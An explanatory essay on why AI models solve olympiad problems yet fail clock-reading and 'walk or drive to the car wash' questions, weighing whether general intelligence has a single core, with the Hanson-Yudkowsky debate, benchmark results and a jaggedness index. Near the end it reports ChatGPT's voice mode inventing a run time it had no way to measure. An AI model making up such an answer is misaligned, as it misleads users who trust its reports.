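# Does the uneven performance of AI models count against a single core of general intelligence?

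## Uneven AI performance and two pictures of general intelligence

Current AI models solve some problems that few people can solve and fail at others that most people find easy. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's top secondary-school mathematicians. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. Metz (2026) compares the two episodes in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, a New York Times story.

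Researchers call this pattern jaggedness. A model is jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from people's, so that success on one task is a poor guide to success on another that people find similar or easier. A pocket calculator is also jagged by this definition, but this isn't puzzling because it only does arithmetic. A chatbot will attempt almost any task a person can describe, so its jaggedness seems relevant to the old question of what general intelligence consists of.

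General intelligence may rest on a single compact ability or mechanism that serves all tasks (the core picture), or it may be a large stock of separately acquired skills and knowledge, with no single part responsible for most of what it can do (the many-tools picture). Other explanations fit uneven AI performance about as well as the many-tools picture does. That picture has initial appeal because it is hard to see why a model that used one ability for every task would solve olympiad geometry problems but overlook that someone going to a repair shop to get a car fixed has to bring the car.

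### History of the term

People noticed that AI's performance was uneven long before they called it "jagged", a term that came in with chatbots. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old child remained very hard to reproduce. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that AI can easily do some tasks but not others that seem about equally difficult. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media, and Mollick replied by pointing to the earlier paper. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note on the phrase's history, concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's wording.

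The change from "frontier" to "intelligence" matters a little. Dell'Acqua and colleagues were describing which tasks AI can handle. Karpathy added a claim about minds. He wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, but that this isn't true of AI models. This contrast with people raises the question of whether intelligence has a single core.

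### How developers train a language model

These chatbots run on large language models. Each model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and continues it. In one stage of building a model, called pretraining, developers feed it enormous quantities of text with the next word missing. The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and a separate training program adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more likely. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell (2026) gives the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he "expected". If that last word is missing, the network should give "expected" a much higher probability than "grapes".

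In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on smaller, more selective material, such as sample conversations and human workers' judgements of which of several replies is best. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, typically in mathematics and programming, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

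As a result, training covers some areas much more thoroughly than others. The Indian Express noted that the internet holds a great deal about what people do on computers and comparatively little about what happens in the physical world. Automatic checks exist for proofs and code, but there are few for tact or for judging whether a business plan is good.

### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

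The fullest statement of both pictures comes from a debate about how fast an AI system could improve itself. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again on stage in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. They used "foom" to mean a sudden, local leap in which one AI goes from unremarkable to far more capable than anything else in the world within weeks or hours.

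Yudkowsky thought this likely, partly because of chimpanzees. Their brains have much the same architecture as ours, with the same large parts, yet humans can do enormously more. A small improvement therefore seems to have led to science and industry. He admitted that this evidence was only suggestive. On stage he compared it to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right does not get you 90% of the way to reaching someone. Hanson doubted that architecture made the difference and put more weight on the social life that let humans work together and accumulate what they learned.

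Hanson's favourite case was Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart understood, well before most people, what computers could do for those who work with ideas. He led a team that built tools for building better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, his team should have far outpaced everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that, beyond a few key insights, an effective tool needs "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

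In 2011 Yudkowsky asked what reason there was to think that the power of human intelligence consists of a thousand pieces. Hanson gave two reasons. Economists who study innovation find that it comes mostly from many small things accumulating and rarely from one big thing, and in his nine years as an AI researcher he had seen new architectures turn out to be old ones under new names. He also cited Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own rules. Its growth slowed and stopped, which Lenat and Hanson both attributed to its having too little knowledge. Yudkowsky replied, fairly, that Lenat had since spent years entering knowledge by hand into a new system, Cyc, and it had not taken off either.

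The answer mattered because improvement would work differently under the two pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general ability is the average of a thousand equally important tools. Making one tool 10% better then raises the average by only 0.01%, and somebody still has to improve the other 999. If all thousand tasks depend on one core, a 10% improvement to the core can improve performance on all of them at once, including the task of improving the core. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, expressed the difference in two formulas. Ordinary progress resembles *y* = *f*(*t*), where ability *y* depends on how long a steady outside effort has continued. Self-improvement resembles *dy*/*dt* = *f*(*y*), where the rate of growth depends on the ability already reached. Interest on a bond works similarly, since the total collected grows linearly if the investor spends the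 interest each year and exponentially if they reinvest it.

The formula does not guarantee an explosion. An optimising compiler translates source code into machine-runnable form and makes it run faster, but if it is applied to itself, it will find one round of improvements and stop. Hanson also objected that economic history is full of feedback loops, such as more people producing more inventions that then support more people, yet no single party has taken over the world that way.

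Language models have since provided some evidence about this disagreement, though neither man had them in mind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions in the book, concludes that Hanson did modestly better overall. He had stressed computing power and the accumulated content of human culture, and the most general systems so far came from training on a significant fraction of everything people have written. He had also warned that "some systems can just be a mass of details". Yudkowsky has claimed some support for his own view, because one fairly simple design turned out to be able to write, translate and program without a special part for each. The reviewer found no clear prediction of this in the book, but a commenter on the review counted very general architectures as an obvious success for Yudkowsky.

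Part of the problem, as the reviewer saw, is that "few insights" does not mean "simple architecture". A handful of physical principles is enough to steer a rocket, but rockets are still complicated. Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, with perhaps one or two important ones, so he did not quite picture the core as a single trick.

The compact thing could also be either the learning algorithm or a mechanism inside the mind that the algorithm produces, and this ambiguity causes more confusion. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two similar views of the brain. On the first, the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, each with its own job. On the second, one general learning algorithm runs throughout the brain, an idea with roots in the discovery that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a simple and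 uniform structure. Someone who holds the second view can accept that an adult brain is full of specialised parts, as long as one procedure built them all. Similarly, a language model's training procedure is compact enough to describe in a paragraph, but it could have produced either a compact mechanism or a large collection of tools. Jaggedness might be evidence about which of these it produced, rather than about whether the procedure itself is compact.

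The apparent complexity of intelligence also can't settle whether it has a single core. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, from Neural Networks and Deep Learning, makes this point with the example of natural selection, a simple principle that turned out to lie behind an immense variety of living things.

### Three readings of a jagged profile

On the many-tools reading, models perform unevenly because intelligence is a collection of tools, and their collection differs from ours. Hanson's view fits this reading, although he was writing long before chatbots. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing puzzle tests, says in The Indian Express that AI lacks general intelligence and instead has "a lot of different skills". This resembles the many-tools reading, but it describes only AI and leaves open whether people have something more. Chollet also seems to suggest that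 general intelligence is something other than having many skills, since he thinks AI has the skills but lacks general intelligence.

According to the coverage explanation, models have a general core but perform unevenly because training covered some tasks far better than others. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) give a similar explanation in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attributing the unevenness to a missing training signal. Some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so a model trained on records of behaviour learns little about them. They also present evidence that existing AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models) are heavily weighted towards abilities that models have already mastered.

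That explains the gaps by coverage, but it doesn't depend on the coverage explanation's other claim, that a core is already in place. The functions on their list include cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and abductive reasoning (reasoning from evidence to its best explanation). Someone who believes today's models lack a core could read the same list as a description of what the core would do.

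On the missing-core view, a general core is possible, people probably have one, and today's models perform unevenly because they don't. Byrnes (2025) defends this view most plainly in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. His evidence for the core is the human cortex, which consists of something like a hundred million repeating units, each with about six layers. He regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The design for the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with that same brain design, unmodified, produced farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. Any of the eight billion people alive today can take up industrial design and work it out without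 someone running a research project first.

Byrnes considers the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies that could make large profits. But he points to mathematics, where proofs that look elegant in hindsight have often taken a very long time to find, and to the theory of causal inference, which stayed muddled for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

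His argument is lopsided, though, in a way that matters for interpreting uneven performance. He gives reasons to think a core exists, but he offers mainly an illustration for his claim that language models lack one and won't gain it through more training. The illustration is that AI systems in mid-2025 were nowhere near founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He says he believes such models will never get there, but that he won't argue for this in that essay. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, a later conversation prompted by how capable the programming tool Claude Code had become, still presents his "brain-like" AI as a qualitatively different next generation.

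Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues more about the models themselves. Ruthenis treats general intelligence as all-or-nothing and supports this idea with two analogies. The first is Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computing system run any program; a system just short of it has a limit that no amount of refinement can remove. The second is probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements leave only one correct way to reason under uncertainty. The analogies show that all-or-nothing abilities can exist, but not that intelligence is one of them.

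Ruthenis uses a small example to explain how a model could seem general without being so. A model is given a prompt that defines a variable with the nonsense name "vulpnftj" and sets it to −1, and it has to compute 3 plus that variable. It outputs 2. The name surely never appeared in its training data, so in a sense the model has learned something new on the spot. Ruthenis argues that it has filled a blank in a ready-made template, and that everything else language models do works the same way. Ruthenis describes a hierarchy in which templates for naming variables sit under templates for arithmetic, which sit under templates for equations, and so on up to something like "do mathematical reasoning", with similar trees for philosophy and physics. On this account, new templates are added only during training, and the model cannot make them itself.

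Ruthenis admits that this would be hard to check. A model that handles a new game may be blending two similar games it already knows. A system with a weak core would also behave mostly like one without, because stored habits would still determine nearly all of its decisions. Ruthenis also concedes that a large enough tree of templates might amount to full general intelligence, if there are only so many truly different kinds of problem, but thinks this would be an extremely inefficient way to get there. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously is quite close to the many-tools picture. Some of the supporting evidence is also out of date. In 2023 Ruthenis could say that the models' ideas felt stale and had led to no scientific breakthroughs, but by June 2026 Mitchell, who is no AI enthusiast, listed help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology among AI's achievements.

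A commenter under the post rejected the whole idea and traced the disagreement back to Hanson. The commenter wrote that logic, planning, strategic games and language had each once seemed to require a core of generality, but each had turned out to consist of separate pieces, like any other technology. The commenter also suggested that there might be a threshold, but one so low that AI crossed it long ago, since some extremely simple machines are Turing-complete. This second possibility is roughly what the coverage explanation needs. If AI acquired the general part early and easily, the differences that show up now are differences in what training has added to it.

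"Jagged Intelligence", a Yale Review essay by the Santa Fe Institute scientist Mitchell, supports the claim that today's models lack something important but gives no support to the claim that they lack a core, so she does not really belong with Byrnes and Ruthenis. She says the inconsistency of these systems arguably results from intrinsic limitations of language models. In her view they lack a body, curiosity, drives of their own, a sense of self and of others, and concern about consequences, none of which looks like a compact mechanism. She also criticises the belief, common in the field, that intelligence exists in a pure form separable from bodies and emotions.

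Her case shows why the claim that today's models have no core should be kept separate from the claim that no such core is possible. Hanson's picture implies both, while Byrnes and Ruthenis accept the first and reject the second. A critic who shows that language models are bundles of heuristics (narrow rules that give right answers for some inputs without computing the general solution) has established only the first. The second requires a further premise, such as that language models are as general as anything can be, and the failures the critic has just listed make that premise hard to defend.

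### How little jaggedness alone decides

An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made it more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a jagged profile has a probability of 0.9 if the many-tools reading is right, 0.8 if the coverage explanation is right, and 0.9 if the missing-core view is right. Suppose also that someone starts by giving each reading a probability of one third. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and divides by the total. The equal thirds cancel, which leaves:

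- many-tools: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.35
- coverage explanation: 0.8 / 2.6 ≈ 0.31
- missing-core: 0.9 / 2.6 ≈ 0.35

That is barely a change from 0.33 each.

The 0.8 is the figure most open to dispute. Someone who thinks a core should even out performance, including where training was thin, might put it at 0.4, which would change the results to about 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41. One reason to keep it high is that defenders of the core picture expected unevenness well before they had chatbots' performance to explain. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that the kind of AI he hoped to build would, when first switched on, do arithmetic immensely faster than a person and perhaps do basic science a bit more slowly. Another reason is that people are also ignorant of what nobody taught them, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

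The figure is lower because of the nature of some failures. If a model gets an obscure point of maritime law wrong, thin coverage in its training text is a plausible explanation. The car question is harder to explain this way, because ordinary text is full of cars and repair shops, and the solution only requires noticing that the car must make the trip too. A defender of the coverage explanation can answer that people rarely write down anything so obvious, so common sense may be exactly what text covers worst. This answer is reasonable, but as the coverage explanation is extended to more kinds of failure, it becomes harder for any failure to count as evidence against it.

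A jagged profile is about as likely under the many-tools reading as under the missing-core view, so it does little to favor either, however one treats the 0.8. More examples of odd failures will not help decide between them. Jaggedness is strong evidence only against the view, which hardly anybody holds, that models have a human-like core and that training has also covered everything evenly.

### Observations on which the readings differ

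Other kinds of evidence distinguish better between the three explanations. One is transfer, the improvement on untrained tasks that comes from training on others, and a single strong transfer result would be much more informative than a long list of errors. Suppose training a model on mathematics alone also made it much better at planning and reading contracts. With invented numbers again, suppose this result has a probability of 0.1 on the many-tools reading, 0.6 on the coverage explanation and 0.2 on the missing-core view. If the result and the jagged profile are independent given each explanation, combining them changes the probabilities of the three explanations to 0.12, 0.64 and 0.24, respectively.

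Four sorts of observation have this character. What one should expect on each reading is roughly as follows.

| Observation | Many-tools | Coverage explanation | Missing-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Training helps close relatives of the trained task | Training helps unlike tasks too | Close relatives only, in today's models; wide transfer in people |
| Correlated scores | Only as far as tests share tools or training | Strong, with dips where coverage is thin | As for many-tools in models; strong in people, because of the core |
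| Internal mechanisms | Many narrow ones | The same one at work in unlike tasks | Narrow ones today; a shared one in a system that has the core |
| How gaps close | One at a time, each after its own training | Quickly once training touches the area, with neighbouring gaps closing too | One at a time, until a new design closes many together |

None of these is a clean test. Transfer depends on how different two tasks are, and nobody has a good measure of that. Ruthenis ran into this difficulty with the new game that might be a blend of two old ones. Correlated scores, on the other hand, can wrongly suggest a single core. If every task draws on many tools and different tasks share some of them, the scores will rise and fall together, and a statistician will find a general factor (a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across tests) even if no tool is more central than the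 rest.

Internal mechanisms are in principle the most direct evidence, but a mechanism can be shared across a few kinds of task or many. A template for mathematical reasoning that works for algebra, geometry and probability is more general than a trick for adding two-digit numbers, but much less general than what Byrnes has in mind. Researchers would need to agree beforehand how widely a mechanism must be shared to count as a core.

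Of the four, the closing of gaps is the easiest to observe and perhaps the easiest to misread. When a company trains a model on a weak spot and the weakness disappears, the result fits both the many-tools reading and the coverage explanation, since targeted training should work under either one. It is more informative to know how much training it took and whether nearby untrained weaknesses also disappeared.

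The right-hand column of the table closely matches the many-tools column on today's models, but differs on people and on systems that do not exist yet. Byrnes expects that once the new kind of algorithm does anything impressive, it will need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research to surpass human ability in essentially every field. A well-known scenario built on language models assumes millions of person-years. His prediction will be easy to check if somebody builds such a system. Until then, evidence that a core of general intelligence is possible must come mostly from humans, and experiments on language models can mainly test whether those models already have one.

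## Tests in which models solve hard problems and fail easy ones

Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points while working in ordinary language and within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* pairs this result with one from ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was correct 50.1% of the time. R&D World, a trade magazine, gives the human figure as 90.1%.

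Models have also done well on hard problems outside the olympiad. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions that require several steps of reasoning, R&D World reports a best model score of 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Anthropic has since claimed that its model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of the model's launch. This claim deserves less weight than a contest result because Anthropic made it about its own product.

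### ClockBench

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025. He made 180 clocks from scratch to avoid overlap with the models' training data, using 36 face designs that mix Roman and Arabic numerals and different orientations. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, each clock comes with four questions, which require a model to read the time (or recognise that the hands show an impossible one), add or subtract an interval, turn one hand by a given angle, and convert the time to other time zones.

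Safar tested five people and 11 models from six companies on reading clocks. The people scored 89.1% and the best model 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives a median error of three minutes for the people and one hour for the best model.

In September 2026, Illingworth found GPT-5.6 Sol Max at the top of the leaderboard with 66.7%, against 90.7% for people. The gap had shrunk from about 76 percentage points to 24 in a year. The human baseline comes from only five people, but it would have to be badly wrong to account for the remaining gap.

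On an older version of the leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons at length before answering, scored 11.1%. Similarly, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and the "Thinking" version 14.4%. If a single reasoning ability served every task, using more of it should not make a model worse at reading clocks. But developers train these versions differently, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap, and a model that has misread the hands gains nothing by reasoning longer about the time. Still, long reasoning accounts for much of models' success at mathematics, and in these results it did not help them read clocks.

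### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four leading models a question similar to the repair-shop one. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The company Opper then asked 53 models once each, and 42 recommended walking. When it repeated the question ten times, only five models gave the right answer, to drive, every time.

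Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried to find out which part of the question produces the answer. They took six fairly small open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect, and computed a score for each version of the question:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. All six models scored between 2.2 and 13.8. These scores are natural logarithms, so 2.2 corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 for walking and 13.8 to about a million to one.

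The researchers then replaced one part of the question at a time and recorded how far the score moved. Replacing the distance moved it a great deal towards driving. Replacing the goal, getting the car washed, hardly moved it, and in one model made walking more likely. Across the six models, the effect of replacing the distance was between 8.7 and 38 times as large as the effect of replacing the goal.

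The exact ratio is unreliable because the goal's effect is close to zero, and dividing by a number near zero gives a large and unstable result. In one model, this effect varied more than sixfold between paraphrases of the same question. In a revised version of the paper, Li and colleagues report ratios of 1.2 to 19 when they replace the words by a different method. They now treat the finding as qualitative, meaning that distance mattered more than the goal, but by an unknown amount.

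Their other experiment on these models is more convincing. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. A model that understood the problem would answer "drive" for the car wash at every distance. Instead, all six shifted gradually from recommending walking to recommending driving as the distance grew, much as they did for the coffee shop, and changed over between 800 metres and 3 kilometres. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, leaned considerably more towards driving when the destination was a car wash, but its answer still depended on the distance, when the goal of washing the car should have settled it.

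The models applied the heuristic "short trip, so walk", which gives the right answer for getting coffee, buying bread or going to the post office, but fails here.

Li and colleagues also wrote 500 questions of this type and ran 14 models on them, including several of the strongest available in early 2026. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly all ten times. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 74.6%. The models did worst on questions in which some object has to be at the destination, averaging 44%.

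Some of the correct answers were also suspect. The researchers removed the hidden obstacle by changing the errand, for example to picking up a gift card from the car wash, which can be done on foot. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on the changed questions. A model that answers "drive" in both cases may simply favour the more laborious option, but it would still get full marks for the original question on an ordinary benchmark.

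The revised version therefore scores models on pairs, presenting each of its 100 scenarios with and without the hidden constraint. Twenty-two people checked that one answer was clearly better in each case. Ten models averaged 92% to 100% correct for most kinds of constraint, but 73% when an object had to be present. When asked whether someone should walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time. They also made the opposite mistake in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, answering as if a removed constraint still applied.

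The newest models in these paired tests were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. A correct answer from a newer model to the original question would not prove much, because the question went viral and has probably entered the training data.

### Causes of the easy failures

Some failures come from the form in which a language model receives text. Software cuts the text into tokens, usually words or pieces of words, and gives the model a number for each. The model therefore doesn't receive "strawberry" as ten letters, which makes it hard to count the Rs. An interviewer in Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick* remarked that models were already good enough for olympiad gold by the time OpenAI could announce that ChatGPT got this count right.

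Reading a clock is partly a vision problem. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog report on experiments with several models, found that they read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels on the dial. Their accuracy collapsed when the tip stopped short of the labels, as an hour hand's does, because the models then had to extend the line to the edge. The report predicts the same trouble with speedometers and pressure gauges.

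Training data may also contribute. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* lists a shortage of clock pictures among the possible causes, and notes that most watches in advertisements show ten past ten. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators for three identical clocks without naming a time, and all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When he asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 most current generators got all three right in only 34% of images. Describing the position of the hands in words did not help, but supplying a drawn dial as a reference raised the figure to 75%.

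Drawing a clock and reading one are different tasks, so this is only indirect evidence about ClockBench. IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported on a more direct study, in which four models failed at reading clocks and improved after training on 5,000 more images. That improvement fits the coverage explanation and the many-tools picture equally well, as does any gap that closes after targeted training.

When a model fails because it can't perceive its input well, the failure is weak evidence about whether it has a general core. People with poor eyesight misread clocks too, and nobody questions their general intelligence. But a capable person who knows about a limitation usually finds a way around it. A model can count the letters in a word by writing them out one by one, so when it guesses instead, it has failed at something besides spelling. R&D World describes a similar case, in which a TikTok creator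 asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time his mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and got the answer "10 minutes and 12 seconds". OpenAI's chief executive said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer, which explains why it didn't know the time but not why it made up an answer.

Other failures might come from misreading what the person wants. According to R&D World, IBM has argued that the car-wash episode shows as much about ambiguous intent as about reasoning. The argument has some merit, because hardly anyone with a dirty car would ask the question, and a charitable reader might suppose the car is already there or the person only wants to ask about prices. The Indian Express called the repair-shop version essentially a trick question.

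But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Human checkers had agreed on the better answer in Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, yet models still missed more than a quarter of those in which an object had to be present. Ambiguity also doesn't fit the models' own explanations. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces a reply that recommends walking because driving such a short distance is inefficient, and the reply never suggests that the car might already be at the car wash. The paper calls this salience bias, meaning that the model bases its answer on the stated distance and doesn't use the unstated requirement.

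That leaves reasoning, in cases where the model has all the information and understands the request. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that a template often corrected the car-wash answer. The model had to fill in the situation and then the task before answering. It answered correctly in 17 of 20 trials, although the template contains no new facts. The task it wrote was about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct trials and about the person in the three failures.

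A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with the template alone. When the template was part of a longer set of instructions like those companies use in real products, the model got 0 of 20 right in one version and 6 of 20 in another. Li and colleagues had little success with similar aids on their 100 paired scenarios. Only one of their 12 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable improvement, of about four percentage points.

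The car-wash failures bear most directly on whether there is a single core of general intelligence, because a general ability should at least pick out the one relevant fact from everything a person or model knows. A defender of the coverage explanation can say that the models have this ability but that a strong habit determines the answer before they use it. The template results partly support that. A sceptic can reply that the template only changes which habit applies, since a sentence about moving a car leads to the word "drive". The sceptic's account seems somewhat better, because it also explains why so much depended on whether the task mentioned the car or the person, and why a few paragraphs of extra instructions undid the improvement. The experiment with varying distances also supports the sceptic's account for the small open models. The evidence is weaker for the larger models, which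 got most of the paired scenarios right.

### The jaggedness index

Single failures, however well explained, don't show how uneven a model is overall. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a way to measure this. For each task *i*, take the model's score *xᵢ*, subtract the human average *μᵢ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σᵢ*, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The result is a z-score:

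*zᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. Computers can beat people by enormous margins at some tasks, so the researchers clip the values at a limit, for instance 3 and −3, to stop one task from swamping the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all *N* tasks, where *z̄* is their mean:

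*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ]

They worked an example with a mathematics contest, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (human mean 6.24, standard deviation 3.5) | 13.20, so *z* = 1.99 | 14.25, so *z* = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (human mean 64.2%, standard deviation 22.8) | 41%, so *z* = −1.02 | 75%, so *z* = 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
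| *J* | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *J* is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. The newer model improved more on its weak task than on its strong one, so its *J* fell by 0.60. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are far too few to support a finding about Gemini.

The example has other problems that adding tasks would not fix. Its mathematics baseline consists of people who are good at mathematics, while its puzzle baseline is closer to the general public. The models' mathematics z-scores would probably reach the limit of 3 with ordinary adults as the baseline, which would give *J* values of about 2.01 and 1.26. Both tests also have maximum scores. A model that answered everything correctly would have z-scores of about 2.50 on the 15-question AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles,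 giving a *J* of 0.47. Models will therefore look smoother as they approach the top of both tests, whether or not their abilities become more even.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Suppose a model has a z-score of −1 on visual puzzles and 2 on everything else. If one task in ten is a visual puzzle, *J* is 0.9, and if half of them are, *J* is 1.5. Morris and colleagues discuss several ways to choose the tasks. One is to use a theory of human cognition, with ten to twenty broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. They connect this approach with *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which compares models with people across domains of human cognition. Another is to use a catalogue of occupational skills. Such catalogues range from 232 work activities to about 14,000 skills.

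A profile of broad human abilities is short enough to read and, unlike a single number such as *J*, shows where a model is weak. But Morris and colleagues warn that human categories may miss abilities that models have and people don't. A good score on a test of "reasoning" also may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

The index cannot show whether intelligence has a core, because it only measures distance from the human pattern. Average human performance has a *J* of exactly 0 by construction, whether the human mind runs on one mechanism or a thousand unrelated tools. A machine that was equally bad at everything would also score 0.

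Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric", and applying the same formula with the two Gemini models as the reference population shows how much the result depends on the human baseline. The models average about 13.7 on AIME, with a standard deviation of 0.53, and 58% on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The average human scores, 6.24 and 64.2%, then become z-scores of −3 (after clipping) and 0.36. That gives people a *J* of about 1.68, higher than either model had on the human baseline. Two models are too few for a sensible baseline, but a larger group of models with similar strengths would also make people look jagged, because people would be good at visual puzzles and poor at contest mathematics by comparison.

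### Choosing questions that models fail

The contrast between olympiad and clock results is also partly due to how people choose the tests. According to The Decoder, Safar built ClockBench on the principle "easy for humans, hard for AI", which benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and SimpleBench also follow. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* describes Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, as built to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts. Olympiad organisers, by contrast, look for problems that very few people can solve.

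An example with invented numbers shows the effect of such selection. Suppose that a model and a person each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. If a benchmark keeps only the 100 questions that the model got wrong, the model will score 0% on it and the person about 90%, although they did equally well on the full set. A second model that is also right 90% of the time, with its own independent mistakes, would score about 90% on the benchmark. That would look like a large improvement, even though the second model is no more accurate than the first on the full set.

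Real models make similar mistakes, so the effect is weaker in practice. Still, when scores on a deliberately difficult benchmark rise quickly, part of the gain may be due to how its makers chose the questions. For example, models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year.

Some easy questions are also faulty, so a model marked wrong on them may have been right. The AI Index cites a review that found invalid questions in several well-known benchmarks, from 2% in one set of mathematics questions to 42% in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

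The clock failures are still real. Selection exaggerates how typical a failure is, but it doesn't make a model misread a clock by an hour, and it can't easily produce a 76-point gap on one coherent skill. Li and colleagues' paired scenarios are useful here because the researchers chose ones that people agreed on, rather than ones that were hard for models. (This favours people, since the same people's judgements defined the right answers.) On that set, models did well on most kinds of hidden constraint and had one marked weakness. These results are less dramatic than the viral examples, but they probably give a more accurate picture.

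### Claude Fable 5.2 in ordinary use

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the phrase "jagged frontier", described working with Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He argues that the model is almost an artificial general intelligence, by which he means one as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He thinks that important gaps remain, but that they are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

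Mollick chose varied tasks for the model. After a single request, it worked out from the code of two existing apps how to control the lights on a small keyboard with light-up keys, then turned the keyboard into a games console. When asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects, using the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, said he would have been impressed by this plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the model could try to run the business.

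The model's weaknesses showed when he asked for an enjoyable online version of a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first attempt was accurate but dreary, with fifteen weeks of pages and tests. When he complained, the model produced a children's game with bells to ring. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered without drawing on what Auden had said on the subject. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but he had to find every one himself.

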